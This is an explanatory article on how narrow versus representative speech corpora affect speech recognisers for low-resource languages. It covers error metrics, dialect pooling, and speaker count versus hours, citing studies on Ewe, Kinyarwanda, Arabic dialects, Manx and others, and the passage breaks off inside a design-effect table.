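# Homogeneous and Representative Speech Data in Speech Recognition for Low-Resource Languages

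## How speech recognisers are trained and what makes a speech corpus narrow

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. A recogniser learns from recordings paired with written transcripts. English has tens of thousands of hours of these, while most languages have a few hours or none. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little transcribed speech for training, however many people speak it. Ewe, spoken mainly in Ghana and Togo, has about five million native speakers, yet *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) puts its largest transcribed collections at around 100 hours.

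A team that wants a recogniser for a low-resource language usually has to record speech itself and decide whose speech to record. It can build a homogeneous, or narrow, corpus, whose recordings are alike in speaker, accent, language, style or recording conditions, or a representative corpus, which covers the variation among the people who will use the system. A narrow corpus is cheaper to collect and its speech is easier to model, but the recogniser works less well for speakers who sound different from the recordings.

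### From a pretrained model to a test score

Most teams building a recogniser for a low-resource language now start from a pretrained model, a neural network that a large laboratory has already trained on speech in many languages. OpenAI trained its Whisper model on about 680,000 hours of web audio with accompanying text. Meta first trained XLS-R and MMS on audio without transcripts, hiding short stretches of each recording and training the network to pick out the sound that belongs in each gap. A network trained this way distinguishes speech sounds well but cannot yet turn them into text. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Meta model of the same name that went through the same stage on 4.3 million hours of audio. With transcribed speech added, it covers more than 1,600 languages.

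The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on the small corpus of the target language. The model transcribes a batch of recordings, and the program measures how far each output is from the human transcript and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. After several thousand of these steps, the model fits the voices, words and spelling of that corpus, whatever they are.

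The amount of speech needed to train a recogniser depends on the language and the model. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, fine-tuned four pretrained models on between 1 and 400 hours of speech in 13 languages. On Ewe, XLS-R got essentially every word wrong after training on one hour. Its word error rate, roughly the share of words it got wrong, fell to 36.7% with 20 hours and 31.2% with 100, so most of the improvement came in the first 20 hours. Another model, W2v-BERT, started much better, at 47.9% after one hour, but finished slightly worse than XLS-R.

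Recordings in the target language are hard to replace. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), in *WaxalNet*, tested models on WAXAL, a corpus of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The best pretrained model that covered all 19 averaged a word error rate of 52.3%, while a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on each language averaged 31.5%. They also fine-tuned a model on 18 of the languages and tested it on the one left out. For Ewe, this raised the error from 57.2% to 96.7%, whereas fine-tuning on Ewe lowered it to 28.7%. The model had already been trained on Ewe in pretraining, so part of the increase is probably due to forgetting. Fine-tuning makes a model better at the kind of speech it is trained on and worse at speech it handled before, which is why the choice of corpus matters. On Lingala, however, a pretrained model did as well as any fine-tuned one.

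Before training, the team sets aside some recordings as a test set to measure the model's accuracy, and usually a second portion, the validation set, to decide when to stop training. The test set should contain recordings, and preferably speakers, that do not appear in the training data. This takes care when a team merges public collections. Keli and colleagues combined three sources into a 175-hour Ewe benchmark and found 699 recordings that appeared in both the training and test portions, along with 51 shared speakers. They removed the duplicate audio but do not claim that the remaining speakers are distinct. The medium-sized version of Whisper, fine-tuned on 159 of those hours, reached a word error rate of 38.0% on the test set.

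### Counting errors

Word error rate (WER) compares the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, the reference. A scoring program lines the two up and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. With *S* substituted words, *D* deleted words, *I* inserted words and *N* words in the reference,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose a speaker says the eight words "the clinic opens at eight on market days" and the recogniser returns "the clinic is open at eight market days". With one substitution ("open" for "opens"), one insertion ("is") and one deletion ("on"), the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%, about the level of the Ewe system above. A reader of that output would still arrive at the right time. If the only error had been "nine" for "eight", the WER would have been 12.5%, but the reader would have arrived an hour late.

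Insertions can push WER past 100%, because *N* counts only the words the speaker said. Whisper generates its transcript piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, and it can get stuck repeating itself. Olufemi and colleagues report that a fine-tuned Whisper model began transcribing a Soga recording correctly, then repeated one word more than a hundred times.

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters in place of words. The clinic sentence has 40 characters, including spaces, and the output has seven character errors, so CER is 17.5%. CER and WER differ most where word boundaries are uncertain. For example, the Ewe system wrote *megafoni* where the reference has *mega foni*, which is two word errors (a substitution and a deletion) but only one character error (the missing space). *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024)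 recommends using CER instead of WER, or at least alongside it, for languages that build long words out of many parts or whose writers disagree about where words end.

CER is also limited because it gives every wrong character the same weight. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) notes that it cannot separate tone errors from other errors, which matters in languages where pitch distinguishes words. Error rates are also hard to compare across writing systems. A character of the Ge'ez script, used for Amharic, stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so one wrong vowel makes a larger share of the word's characters wrong. Olufemi and colleagues found that CER was 41% of WER in Amharic but only 17% in Shona, which uses the Latin alphabet.

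Scoring rules also affect WER. When Keli and colleagues removed punctuation and accent marks from the reference and recognised transcripts, the WER of their best system fell from 38.0% to 31.0%, with no change to the recogniser. Adding Bible readings and speech in Mina, a closely related variety, had more than tripled the number of training recordings but lowered WER by less than two percentage points. A WER is meaningful only when compared with another from the same test set, scored under the same rules.

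### Errors by group

A single figure for a whole test set is an average over everyone in it. To see how a recogniser treats different people, an evaluator sorts the test recordings by group and computes WER within each one. Take an invented language with three dialects:

| Dialect | Words in test set | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 7,000 | 1,400 | 20% |
| Eastern | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
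| Northern | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| All speakers | 10,000 | 2,600 | 26% |

The group gap is the difference in error rate between groups, here 40 points between the capital and the north. The worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group, here 60% in the north. Reporting both is useful because the gap can shrink when recognition gets worse for the other groups. If a change to the model raised the error rates for the capital and the east to 55%, the gap would shrink to five points, but the north's error rate would still be 60%.

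Computing these figures requires knowing which group each speaker belongs to, and many corpora leave that out. In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) list a speaker number, age bracket, gender, language and kind of place for each recording, but not dialect, and they acknowledge that the corpus may not capture the full range of dialects. An evaluator can therefore compare men with women in WAXAL, but has to find out the speakers' dialects some other way.

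### The separate ways a corpus can be narrow

People often speak of a corpus as diverse or not, as if diversity were one quantity. It is several, and they vary independently.

The most obvious way a speech corpus can be narrow is by having few speakers. BibleTTS holds over 80 hours of studio speech in six African languages, with a single speaker in each recording set. WAXAL has 5,021 contributors. Keren and colleagues planned to record ten speakers for an hour each in some 350 to 400 languages. They could not always find ten, so in some languages fewer people recorded for longer, which kept the hours as planned but made the corpus narrower.

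Those speakers may differ in accent or dialect. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, has no *l* sound, and some people who grew up with it pronounce Swahili *kula* ("eat") much like *kura* ("vote"), though the word and grammar they use are standard Swahili. A dialect also differs in words and grammar. Twi and Fante, both varieties of Akan in Ghana, differ in vocabulary, spelling and sound, so a recogniser trained only on Twi has no written examples of some Fante words. Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, warn that linguists still debate these definitions, and that calling one way of speaking "standard" tends to hide the others.

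Code-switching is moving between two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence. A Nairobi office worker might say *nitakuja kesho* after work ("I will come tomorrow after work"). Swahili is the matrix language, the main one that supplies the frame, and English is the embedded language. The switch can even fall inside a word, as in *amedownload*, "she has downloaded", where Swahili prefixes are attached to an English verb. Code-switching is separate from accent, so a speaker with a strong accent may never switch. Researchers measure the amount of mixing with the Code-Mixing Index, but a corpus that admits only one language at a time contains no mixing to measure.

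Style refers to whether speakers read from a prompt or speak spontaneously. People reading aloud tend to be tenser and more formal, and they articulate more carefully. Collecting only read speech can also exclude people with limited literacy in the language, so an earlier Ewe project asked contributors to describe pictures instead. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned one model on spontaneous speech and another on read speech in the same six languages. On each style, the model trained on the other style had a WER about six or seven points higher than the model trained on that style.

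Many low-resource languages have no single standard spelling system, and inconsistent spelling was among the most common transcript faults that Keren and colleagues found. A team can impose one convention, which gives the model a consistent target but doesn't suit people who write differently. Romansh, a language of Switzerland, has several regional written forms, and Keren and colleagues kept two of them, Vallader and Sutsilvan, under separate labels. Even trained transcribers who follow a standard disagree a little. In WAXAL, two transcribers of the same recording differed by 4.8% of characters on average.

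The last factor is the recording channel, meaning the microphone, the room and the noise. Studio speech is narrow in this respect no matter how many people are recorded. Quality control can narrow a corpus further. Keren and colleagues classed a crowing rooster, car horns and strong wind as critical faults, and left out material that failed their checks and could not be repaired. Such rules keep the transcripts reliable, but people will also use the system in places with roosters and car horns.

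A corpus can be very wide in one of these respects and very narrow in another:

| Corpus | Wide in | Narrow or unknown in |
|---|---|---|
| MMS-lab | Languages (1,107) | Style and subject: scripted readings, mostly religious |
| FLEURS | Languages (102) | Style: scripted sentences, about 12 hours per language |
| BibleTTS | Little besides its six languages | Speakers, style, subject and channel |
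| WAXAL | Speakers, style and places | Dialect, which it does not record |

Keren and colleagues trained one model on the narrow MMS-lab corpus alone and another on a mixture of corpora that included it, then tested both on FLEURS. Every FLEURS language was in MMS-lab, so both models had been trained on all of them. CER was 35.7% for the MMS-lab model and 12.0% for the mixture model, which had the advantage of FLEURS training data. When they removed that data from the mixture, CER was 21.0%. The mixture had more recordings as well as more varied ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining difference comes from variety alone.

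### What existing African collections look like

The fullest survey of what teams have recorded is a 2025 systematic review by Imam, Belay and colleagues, *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages*. They searched five databases for work from January 2020 to July 2025, screened 2,062 records and kept 71 papers, which together describe 74 datasets in 111 languages.

The datasets vary widely in size. Eighteen hold under ten hours, 17 hold more than a hundred, and another 17 have no stated length. The review gives a total of 11,206 hours in its summary but about 33,197 in its body. The difference almost exactly matches a collection of Kinyarwanda YouTube audio, whose 22,000 hours have no transcripts and so can't be used directly for fine-tuning. Without that collection, the whole continent's recordings come to about a fifth of the 55,000 transcribed hours in LibriHeavy,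 an English dataset. Amharic appears in 15 or more datasets, and Fon and Dagbani in one each.

Most of the recorded speech is read aloud, and little of it is spontaneous. Eight of the 13 corpora that Nahabwe and colleagues gathered for their own experiments are also read speech. Of the 74 datasets in the review, 34 cover a single African language and only three contain code-switching. The eleven labelled "dialectal" contain English with African accents. They may help a Nigerian doctor dictate notes in English, but they don't help someone speaking a minority dialect of Hausa. Some of the Amharic collections include regional dialects, such as those of Gojjam, Wollo and Shewa, but the review has no separate category for such datasets.

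Imam and colleagues rated 63.5% of the datasets at high risk of bias and the rest at moderate risk. The most common reason was small size, followed by reliance on radio and broadcast speech, then scripted reading. Their search ended in mid-2025, before the release of WAXAL and the Omnilingual collection, which both add a good deal of spontaneous speech. The newer data may also cover more dialects, but this can't be checked for WAXAL because it does not label its speakers' dialects.

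## What narrow speech data makes easier

Many teams record a narrow range of speech because they have little money, but there are also technical reasons to do so. A recogniser makes better use of a small corpus when the recordings are alike, and teams can collect and check the corpus faster.

### Fewer pronunciations and one spelling

Suppose a word occurs 60 times in a ten-hour speech corpus. If all the speakers pronounce it the same way, the recogniser has 60 examples of one pronunciation to learn from, but if they come from four regions with different pronunciations, it has about 15 of each. A pretrained model already distinguishes most of the sounds, so 15 may be plenty. But many words in a small corpus occur only two or three times, and some of their pronunciations may never appear in the training data.

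Variation can also make different words sound alike. When some Swahili speakers pronounce *kula* like *kura*, the model can't always tell the two apart by sound and has to rely on the surrounding words.

Inconsistent spelling is a harder problem, because more recordings don't solve it. Suppose transcribers write the same spoken word one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. Nothing in the sound indicates which spelling a transcriber chose. The best a recogniser can do is always write the commoner one, and the scoring program will still mark it wrong 30% of the time. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the text *Y* remains for someone who has heard the sound *X*:

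H(*Y*|*X*) = −Σ P(*y*|*X*) log₂ P(*y*|*X*),

where the sum runs over the possible spellings *y*. It is zero when each sound pattern has one spelling, and about 0.88 bits in the 70/30 example.

*When Multiple Scripts Matter* (2026) applies this measure to Korean clinical speech, in which transcribers can write many terms and numbers either in Korean script or in Roman letters and digits. Fine-tuning Whisper on transcripts entirely in Korean script lowered its CER by 3.83 points, to 6.16%. In a comparison of different mixtures, transcripts that kept the terms in Roman letters and digits gave the highest CER, 69.17%. Such a high error suggests that training partly failed, so the result is better evidence that script affects accuracy than of the size of the effect.

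In languages without a settled spelling, variant spellings occur throughout the vocabulary. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) lists at least four ways of writing one verb, with different spacing, and seven forms of one suffix, of which the Kurdish Academy of Language recognises two. Some of the resulting errors are counted only because the recogniser's spelling, though valid, differs from the reference. For *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026), transcribers made new references in 22 languages, keeping the recogniser's spelling wherever it was valid, and word error rate (WER) fell substantially.

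In *Dialect Matters*, Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) looked for the same effect across Indian language varieties written in Devanagari. They ran one Hindi recogniser on all of them and counted the words that occurred only once in each variety's transcripts, a rough sign of inconsistent spelling. Varieties with more such words had higher WERs (a correlation of 0.705). The correlation with CER was not significant, which is consistent with spelling being the cause, since a variant spelling counts as a whole wrong word in WER but only a wrong letter or two in CER. However, words can also be rare because a variety has a rich vocabulary, and the varieties with the most words that occur only once may be the least like Hindi.

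Making the spelling consistent can hurt accuracy when the corpus is tiny. Faetar, a language of southern Italy, has no standard spelling, and its transcripts record pronunciations, so the same word appears in several forms. In *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark*, Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025) grouped the 2,769 forms in a one-hour training set under 1,910 headwords and rewrote the transcripts with one form per word. They fine-tuned Meta's MMS model on each version. The phone error rate, which counts wrong speech sounds the way CER counts wrong characters, was 31.6% with the original transcripts and 36.2% with the rewritten ones. The model trained on the originals still did better, at 33.8%, when scored against the rewritten test transcripts.

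A narrow corpus probably makes standard spelling easier to learn, because speakers who sound alike give each written word fewer pronunciations. Transcripts can spell words as they are pronounced or use one standard spelling for each word. Most users want the standard spelling. With an hour of speech, a model can learn to transcribe sounds, but it has few chances to learn that three pronunciations belong to one written word. It needs more recordings to learn standard spellings when pronunciations vary more.

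### Recruiting and checking

A team that records in one town needs one recruiter, one set of instructions and a group of checkers who all speak the local variety. For each added dialect, the team also needs people who can judge whether an unfamiliar form is a transcription mistake or part of the dialect.

Checking is often the larger share of the work. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, measured how long it takes for Bambara, a language of Mali that few people write. Over 25 working days, ten transcribers corrected machine-made transcripts of 53.6 hours of spontaneous speech, spending about 36 hours on each hour of audio. Three of them took about 30 hours per hour of audio during one observed day, without the power cuts and poor connections they had at home. Professional transcribers of English typically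 take three to six hours per hour of audio.

The transcribers had trouble with subtle dialect differences, and strong accents slowed them down. But Diarra and colleagues did not time transcription separately for each dialect, and most of the transcribers they surveyed had studied written Bambara for less than three years, so it is unclear how much time a single dialect would have saved.

Recording people reading aloud avoids most of the transcription work, because the prompt is already the transcript and a checker only has to confirm that the speaker read it correctly. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* holds 2,384 hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, so the corpus is narrow in style but includes many speakers (1,179). The method depends on having enough people who read the language comfortably, so it suits Kinyarwanda better than Bambara.

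### Error against hours of data

Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025), in *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, measured how far a modest corpus goes. They fine-tuned the large version of Whisper on eight subsets of a Kinyarwanda collection and tested each model on the same 1,000 recordings. These are the results for seven of the subsets, along with Whisper before any fine-tuning:

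| Hours of training speech | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.41% | 25.39% |
| 1 | 47.63% | 16.97% |
| 50 | 12.51% | 3.31% |
| 100 | 10.90% | 2.84% |
| 200 | 9.82% | 2.56% |
| 500 | 8.24% | 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 7.65% | 1.98% |
| About 1,400 | 7.14% | 1.88% |

Akera and colleagues consider a WER below 13% practical, meaning good enough for transcription that a person then corrects. Going from 50 to 200 hours lowered WER by 2.7 points, and lowering it by another 2.7 took 1,200 more hours, for a total of 1,400. They tested nothing between 1 and 50 hours, so 20 or 30 hours might have done nearly as well as 50.

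The 50-hour figure does not hold for other models and languages. Nahabwe and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on read Kinyarwanda speech, and WER was 49% with 50 hours of data and 32.4% with 200. Across their languages, WER at 50 hours ranged from 2.1% in Afrikaans to 49.7% in Luganda, depending partly on the model. They attribute the low error rates in Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu to read speech, which they found needs fewer hours than conversation. But their Kinyarwanda and Luganda recordings were also read aloud, so read speech cannot be the whole explanation.

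Even within one language, similar amounts of data can give very different results. In *GigaSpeech 3*, a project on Arabic dialects, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) first trained a recogniser from scratch for each of five dialects on 51 to 63 hours of hand-transcribed speech. The word error rate was 13.17% for Saudi Arabic and 58.88% for Syrian.

The Kinyarwanda collection was uniform mainly in how it was made. Each recording has one speaker and little background noise, and Akera and colleagues removed about 7,000 mislabelled examples before training. *Murakaza Neza !*, a tutorial for a 2025 Kinyarwanda competition that seems to have used the same collection, describes one part of it, which has 90,163 training recordings of about 20 seconds each. In these, men and women of different ages describe pictures, so the speakers were not especially alike, although the data does not record their dialects.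 The experiment shows how well a large pretrained model can do with 50 hours of clean, consistently made recordings. It did not compare few speakers with many, so it is not evidence that similar speakers help. Akera and colleagues acknowledge that the test recordings also lack the noise and variety of speakers found in real use, so 12.51% is probably optimistic.

Their second experiment concerned transcript quality. They fine-tuned Whisper on about 270 hours of Kikuyu and scored it on 6,910 recordings, with a median WER of 26.3%. They then used automatic rules to sort the 2,187 recordings with a WER of 40% or more:

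| Cause assigned by the rules | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or unclear reference transcript | 844 | 38.6% |
| Very long text | 114 | 5.2% |
| Repetition by the recogniser | 96 | 4.4% |
| Several causes | 78 | 3.6% |
| Other or unclear | 1,055 | 48.2% |

Faulty references were the largest identified cause, at 38.6% of the failures, but nearly half of the failures had no identified cause. The 38.6% may also be too high. The rules tagged a reference as faulty if it contained noise markers such as "(inaudible)", if more than 15% of its characters were not letters, or if it was very short and the WER was high. A correct two-word reference could meet the last condition, because one misrecognised word gives a WER of 50%.

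Errors in the test transcripts distort the measurement but don't necessarily make the recogniser worse. The same errors in training data would teach the model wrong spellings, but Akera and colleagues did not correct the Kikuyu transcripts and retrain to measure the benefit. Still, their result supports spending money on transcript quality, which a team can do whether its speakers come from one village or the whole country.

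### Pooled and separate models

If narrow data is easier to learn from, adding other varieties to the training data might make a recogniser worse at each one. One way to test this is to compare a pooled model, trained on several dialects or languages together, with a separate model for each.

Olufemi and colleagues trained Omnilingual models on the WAXAL languages, with one model for each language, one for each family of related languages, and one for all 19. For the 15 languages that had a relative in the corpus, the family models had a word error rate (WER) 0.6 points higher on average than separate models. WER rose most in the Kwa family of West Africa (1.2 points) and fell slightly for the two Semitic languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. The single model for all 19 languages had a WER 1.0 point higher on average than the separate models.

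These gaps are small, and Olufemi and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of about one point might not recur in a second run. Every model also got the same number of training steps, so the 19-language model went through its data about once, while the separate models went through theirs 10 to 70 times. Training the 19-language model four times longer reduced the gap to 0.7 points, but some of the languages with less data got worse, including Acholi, which went from 33.1% to 35.0%. Omnilingual was also pretrained on all 19 languages, so even the separate models started from a pooled one.

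Dialects of one language are closer to the choice most teams face. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Multi-Dialectal Arabic ASR via Whisper Fine-Tuning*, Özyilmaz, Coler and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) fine-tuned Whisper small on Gulf, Levantine, Iraqi, Egyptian and Maghrebi (North African) Arabic, with at most 20 hours per dialect. They repeated each training run with three random splits of the data. A single model trained on all the dialects came close to the separate dialect models, with an average reported loss of 8.42% in WER and 3.37% in CER. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or proportions.

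I would not lean heavily on this comparison.

Error rates averaged above 80% across all the models and test sets, so none of these recognisers was close to usable. The pooled model also trained on about 4.5 times as much speech as the separate models for dialects with 20 hours of data, and about seven times as much as the Iraqi Arabic model, which had only 13 hours. Özyilmaz and colleagues did not standardise dialect spellings, which may have inflated the errors of both kinds of model.

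Liu and colleagues worked with far more data. They used the small hand-transcribed sets to build a first recogniser for each dialect, had those recognisers transcribe web audio, and trained new models on the resulting 39,000 hours. Their pooled model writes a dialect label and then the transcript, so it has to guess the dialect first. They also tested it with the correct label supplied:

| Dialect | Separate models | Pooled, dialect guessed | Pooled, dialect given |
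|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 33.64% | 36.78% | 35.29% |
| Egyptian | 29.32% | 32.80% | 29.16% |
| Iraqi | 29.99% | 28.85% | 27.84% |
| Saudi | 12.12% | 12.81% | 12.62% |
| Syrian | 14.25% | 16.33% | 13.18% |
| Average WER | 23.86% | 25.51% | 23.62% |

The pooled model is 1.65 points worse than the separate models when it has to identify the dialect and 0.24 points better when it doesn't. The second comparison is fairer, because Liu and colleagues tested each separate model only on its own dialect. A service that ran five separate models would also have to work out which one to use for each caller, and would sometimes choose wrongly. The pooled model identified the dialect correctly in only 58% to 74% of recordings, depending on the dialect. Its most common error was labeling dialect speech as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and education.

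*Jointly Improving Dialect Identification and ASR in Indian Languages* (2026) also found that wrong dialect labels increase errors. Putting a dialect label before the transcript lowered WER from 17.93% to 17.43% on recordings where the model identified the dialect correctly, but raised it from 20.74% to 21.85% where it did not. A model that combined evidence about the dialect from the audio and the text avoided this increase, with WERs of 17.14% and 20.72% on the same two groups.

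On eight test sets from three outside collections, the pooled Arabic model had a lower average word error rate than the separate models, 31.95% against 34.39%, even when it had to guess the dialect. One of these sets contains only about three minutes of speech, and without it the averages are 30.8% and 32.2%. The advantage depends on the source, since the separate models did better on four of the eight sets, including all three from outside the MASC collection of YouTube speech.

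These Arabic systems differed in more than pooling. The pooled model had a larger vocabulary of word pieces and extra training data in Modern Standard Arabic, while the separate Saudi and Syrian models went through four additional rounds of refinement. Liu and colleagues say their study is not a controlled measurement of what dialects gain from one another.

Mixing varieties can reduce accuracy more when one dominates the data. Dhasmana and colleagues tested two models on Haryanvi, a variety of northern India that neither had trained on. A model fine-tuned on 101.7 hours, nearly all of it Hindi, had a WER of 93.0%, while one fine-tuned on only the 1.7 hours from two smaller dialects had 51.3%. The first model's CER was 145%, a sign of many insertions, so the excess of Hindi was probably not the only problem in that run. In two similar comparisons, leaving out the larger languages lowered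 WER by 5.9 points for one dialect and 0.8 for another.

Overall, mixing varieties seems to raise WER by about a point or less when the data is reasonably balanced and the system has information about which variety is being spoken. That is a weak argument for recording only one dialect. But in all of these comparisons, the pooled model was trained on the combined data of the separate models. The comparisons therefore don't test the choice a team with money for 50 hours has to make, between 50 hours of one dialect and, say, ten hours of each of five.

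### When a narrow first system is reasonable

A narrow corpus suits a system that will only transcribe the people recorded in it. This is the case for a linguist who has recorded a community and transcribed a small part of the collection. *Error Rate is Not Enough* (2026) studies this situation with as little as 48 minutes of speech from four speakers of Nashta. It deliberately includes the same people in the training and test recordings because the recogniser is meant to transcribe more of their speech. *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025), which also trains on small fieldwork collections, lists shared speakers as a limitation because they may inflate the accuracy. An error rate measured on shared speakers is a fair estimate for the rest of the linguist's archive but a poor one for speakers in a neighbouring community.

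Narrow data can also suit a service for a single region. If a farmers' phone line covers one district, phone recordings of that district's speech may represent its callers better than a national corpus would. The team still has to check who is calling, because districts contain migrants, and older and younger people may speak differently.

A first pilot can also be narrow, as long as its purpose is to settle the spelling rules, train the checkers and test the method. The pilot's recogniser can draft transcripts for the next round of recording, as in the Arabic project, where the final models had lower error rates than the ones that drafted their training data. But Liu and colleagues started with 51 to 63 hours of hand-transcribed speech from each dialect. A recogniser trained on only one dialect will probably produce its worst drafts for the dialects added next, and those drafts will need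 the most correction.

A pilot's error rate may not apply to people unlike its speakers, and fine-tuning on a new dialect may not be enough to extend the system later. Fine-tuning can erase what a model has already learned, as the WAXAL experiments with left-out languages suggest, so it is safer to keep the original recordings and retrain on old and new together. Noting each speaker's home area and first language from the beginning also helps. This takes a minute, and the information is hard to reconstruct years later, when someone wants to know whom the system serves badly.

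## Number of speakers, hours per speaker and number of accents

A team with a fixed number of hours of speech needs to know the separate effects of variety and quantity, which the pooling comparisons could not show. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time: the number of speakers, the minutes each one recorded, or the number of accents among them. They scored the models mainly on accents absent from the training data.

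### More speakers in the same number of hours

English, Spanish and Mandarin are not low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues chose them because good public collections label their speakers' accents, and they imitated scarcity by fine-tuning on a few hours at a time. They started from the version of Meta's MMS model with 300 million weights. In the main experiments, all the training speakers of a language shared one accent:

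| Language | Training accent | Unseen test accents | Test speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | American | Non-native: first language Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese | 6 |
| Spanish | Mexican | Four from Spain, including the Canary Islands | 647 |
| Mandarin | Anhui province | Seven other regions of China | 43 |

For each setting they trained three models, on different random sets of speakers where the collection had enough of them, and averaged the CERs. These are the results when the total duration stays the same and more people share it:

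| Language | Total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

More speakers lowered the error in all three languages, but by very different amounts. In English, nearly all the gain came between five and ten speakers. The Spanish gain of 0.6 points is small compared with the variation among the five-speaker runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.4.

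The Mandarin gain of 20 points is the easiest to misread, because none of the Mandarin models trained on 2.5 hours of speech worked well enough to be useful. At five hours, going from one speaker to 15 lowered CER only from 23.1% to 21.3%. One person reading for five hours gave a much better Mandarin recogniser than 15 people reading for 2.5 hours in total (39.9%). When a corpus is that small, doubling it can help more than adding speakers.

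The number of speakers can also matter more than the hours of speech. Ten minutes of speech from each of ten Mandarin speakers gave a substantially lower CER than 30 minutes from each of five speakers, despite totaling a third less speech.

In English and Spanish, adding speakers at five hours of data helped more when the starting point was a single speaker. As the number of speakers rose from one to 15, CER fell from 19.8% to 15.6% in English and from 8.7% to 7.4% in Spanish, mostly with the first few added speakers. Longer recordings from each person also lowered the error when the number of speakers stayed the same. In Spanish, extra hours helped more when they were spread across more speakers. Yong and colleagues recommend recruiting more people before asking the same people for longer recordings, and their results support this as long as the total does not fall to a couple of hours.

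### One voice for forty hours

Eight of the American audiobook readers in the English collection had recorded more than 40 hours each, so Yong and colleagues fine-tuned models on one reader at a time, using up to 40 hours of speech, and scored them on three English test sets. On FLEURS and a set of about 4,500 sentences read by Americans, CER fell steadily as the hours increased. On the third set, which contained non-native speech, it stayed at about 20%. Fine-tuning on a total of five hours from 15 Americans had lowered CER on non-native speech to 15.6%.

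The extra hours from one reader improved recognition of other Americans, so the model was learning more than a single person's voice. But what it learned did not carry over to people who pronounce English differently. A team that tests only on speakers like those it recorded would see the error fall with every added hour and could easily conclude it was collecting the right data.

Small language communities sometimes have no choice, because one enthusiast has made most of the recordings. Bartley and Ragni (2025), in *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, built recognisers for Manx, which has about 2,200 speakers, and Cornish, which has about 600. For Manx they trained an older kind of recogniser from scratch, without a pretrained model, and compared one reader with a group of more than ten people. These are the WERs on three kinds of test speech:

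| Training speech | Careful | Read | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes, many speakers | 53.2% | 62.2% | 79.8% |
| 16 minutes, one speaker | 75.9% | 85.4% | 97.6% |
| 102 minutes, many speakers | 34.9% | 37.9% | 59.3% |
| 102 minutes, one speaker | 79.4% | 87.5% | 97.8% |

Increasing the speech from a single speaker more than sixfold made the recogniser slightly worse on every test. The number of speakers is only part of the explanation, because the single speaker read literature, while the many-speaker set mixed lessons, religious readings and interviews, the same three kinds of speech as the tests. Some people may also appear in both the training and test recordings of the many-speaker set. The comparison shows how badly a corpus with one voice and one style can do, but it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the style.

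The Cornish corpus has the same problem on a larger scale. Bartley and Ragni fine-tuned the large version of Whisper on 39 hours of speech from one reader. WER was 7.7% on further read speech from the same source and 72.6% on a five-minute interview with one person. They attribute the gap mainly to training on a single voice, but the interview was also conversational, while the training speech was all read aloud.

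The number of speakers is not enough to describe a speech collection if one person made most of the recordings. One of the Manx word collections has more than ten contributors, but a single speaker made most of its recordings. A recogniser trained on 16 minutes of it got 97.4% of words wrong on careful speech, compared with 53.9% for one trained on the same amount from a collection with recordings spread more evenly across speakers. The first collection also has shorter clips and fewer different words, which probably account for some of the difference.

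### The design effect

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. Interviewing 100 people in one village tells a researcher less about a country than interviewing 100 people in 100 villages, because neighbours resemble each other. Lynn and Gabler trace the usual correction, the design effect, to the statistician Leslie Kish's work of 1965. If each cluster (here, a village) contributes *m* observations, the variance of the survey's estimate is larger than that of a simple random sample by the factor

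deff = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The symbol ρ stands for the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation that lies between clusters. If neighbours are no more alike than strangers, ρ is 0 and clustering does no harm. If everyone in a cluster is identical, ρ is 1, and as Littenberg and MacLean (2006) point out in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them. Dividing the number of observations *N* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

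*n*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

To apply this to a speech corpus, treat each speaker as a cluster and each utterance as an observation. Suppose a team has 3,000 utterances, about five hours at six seconds each, and ρ is 0.1. With five speakers, each contributes 600 utterances, the design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.1 = 60.9, and the effective sample is 3,000 / 60.9, or about 49. With 15 speakers, each contributes 200, the design effect is 20.9 and the effective sample is about 144. The table adds two other speaker counts and a smaller value of ρ:

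| Speakers | Utterances each | Effective sample, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample, ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 10 | 49 |
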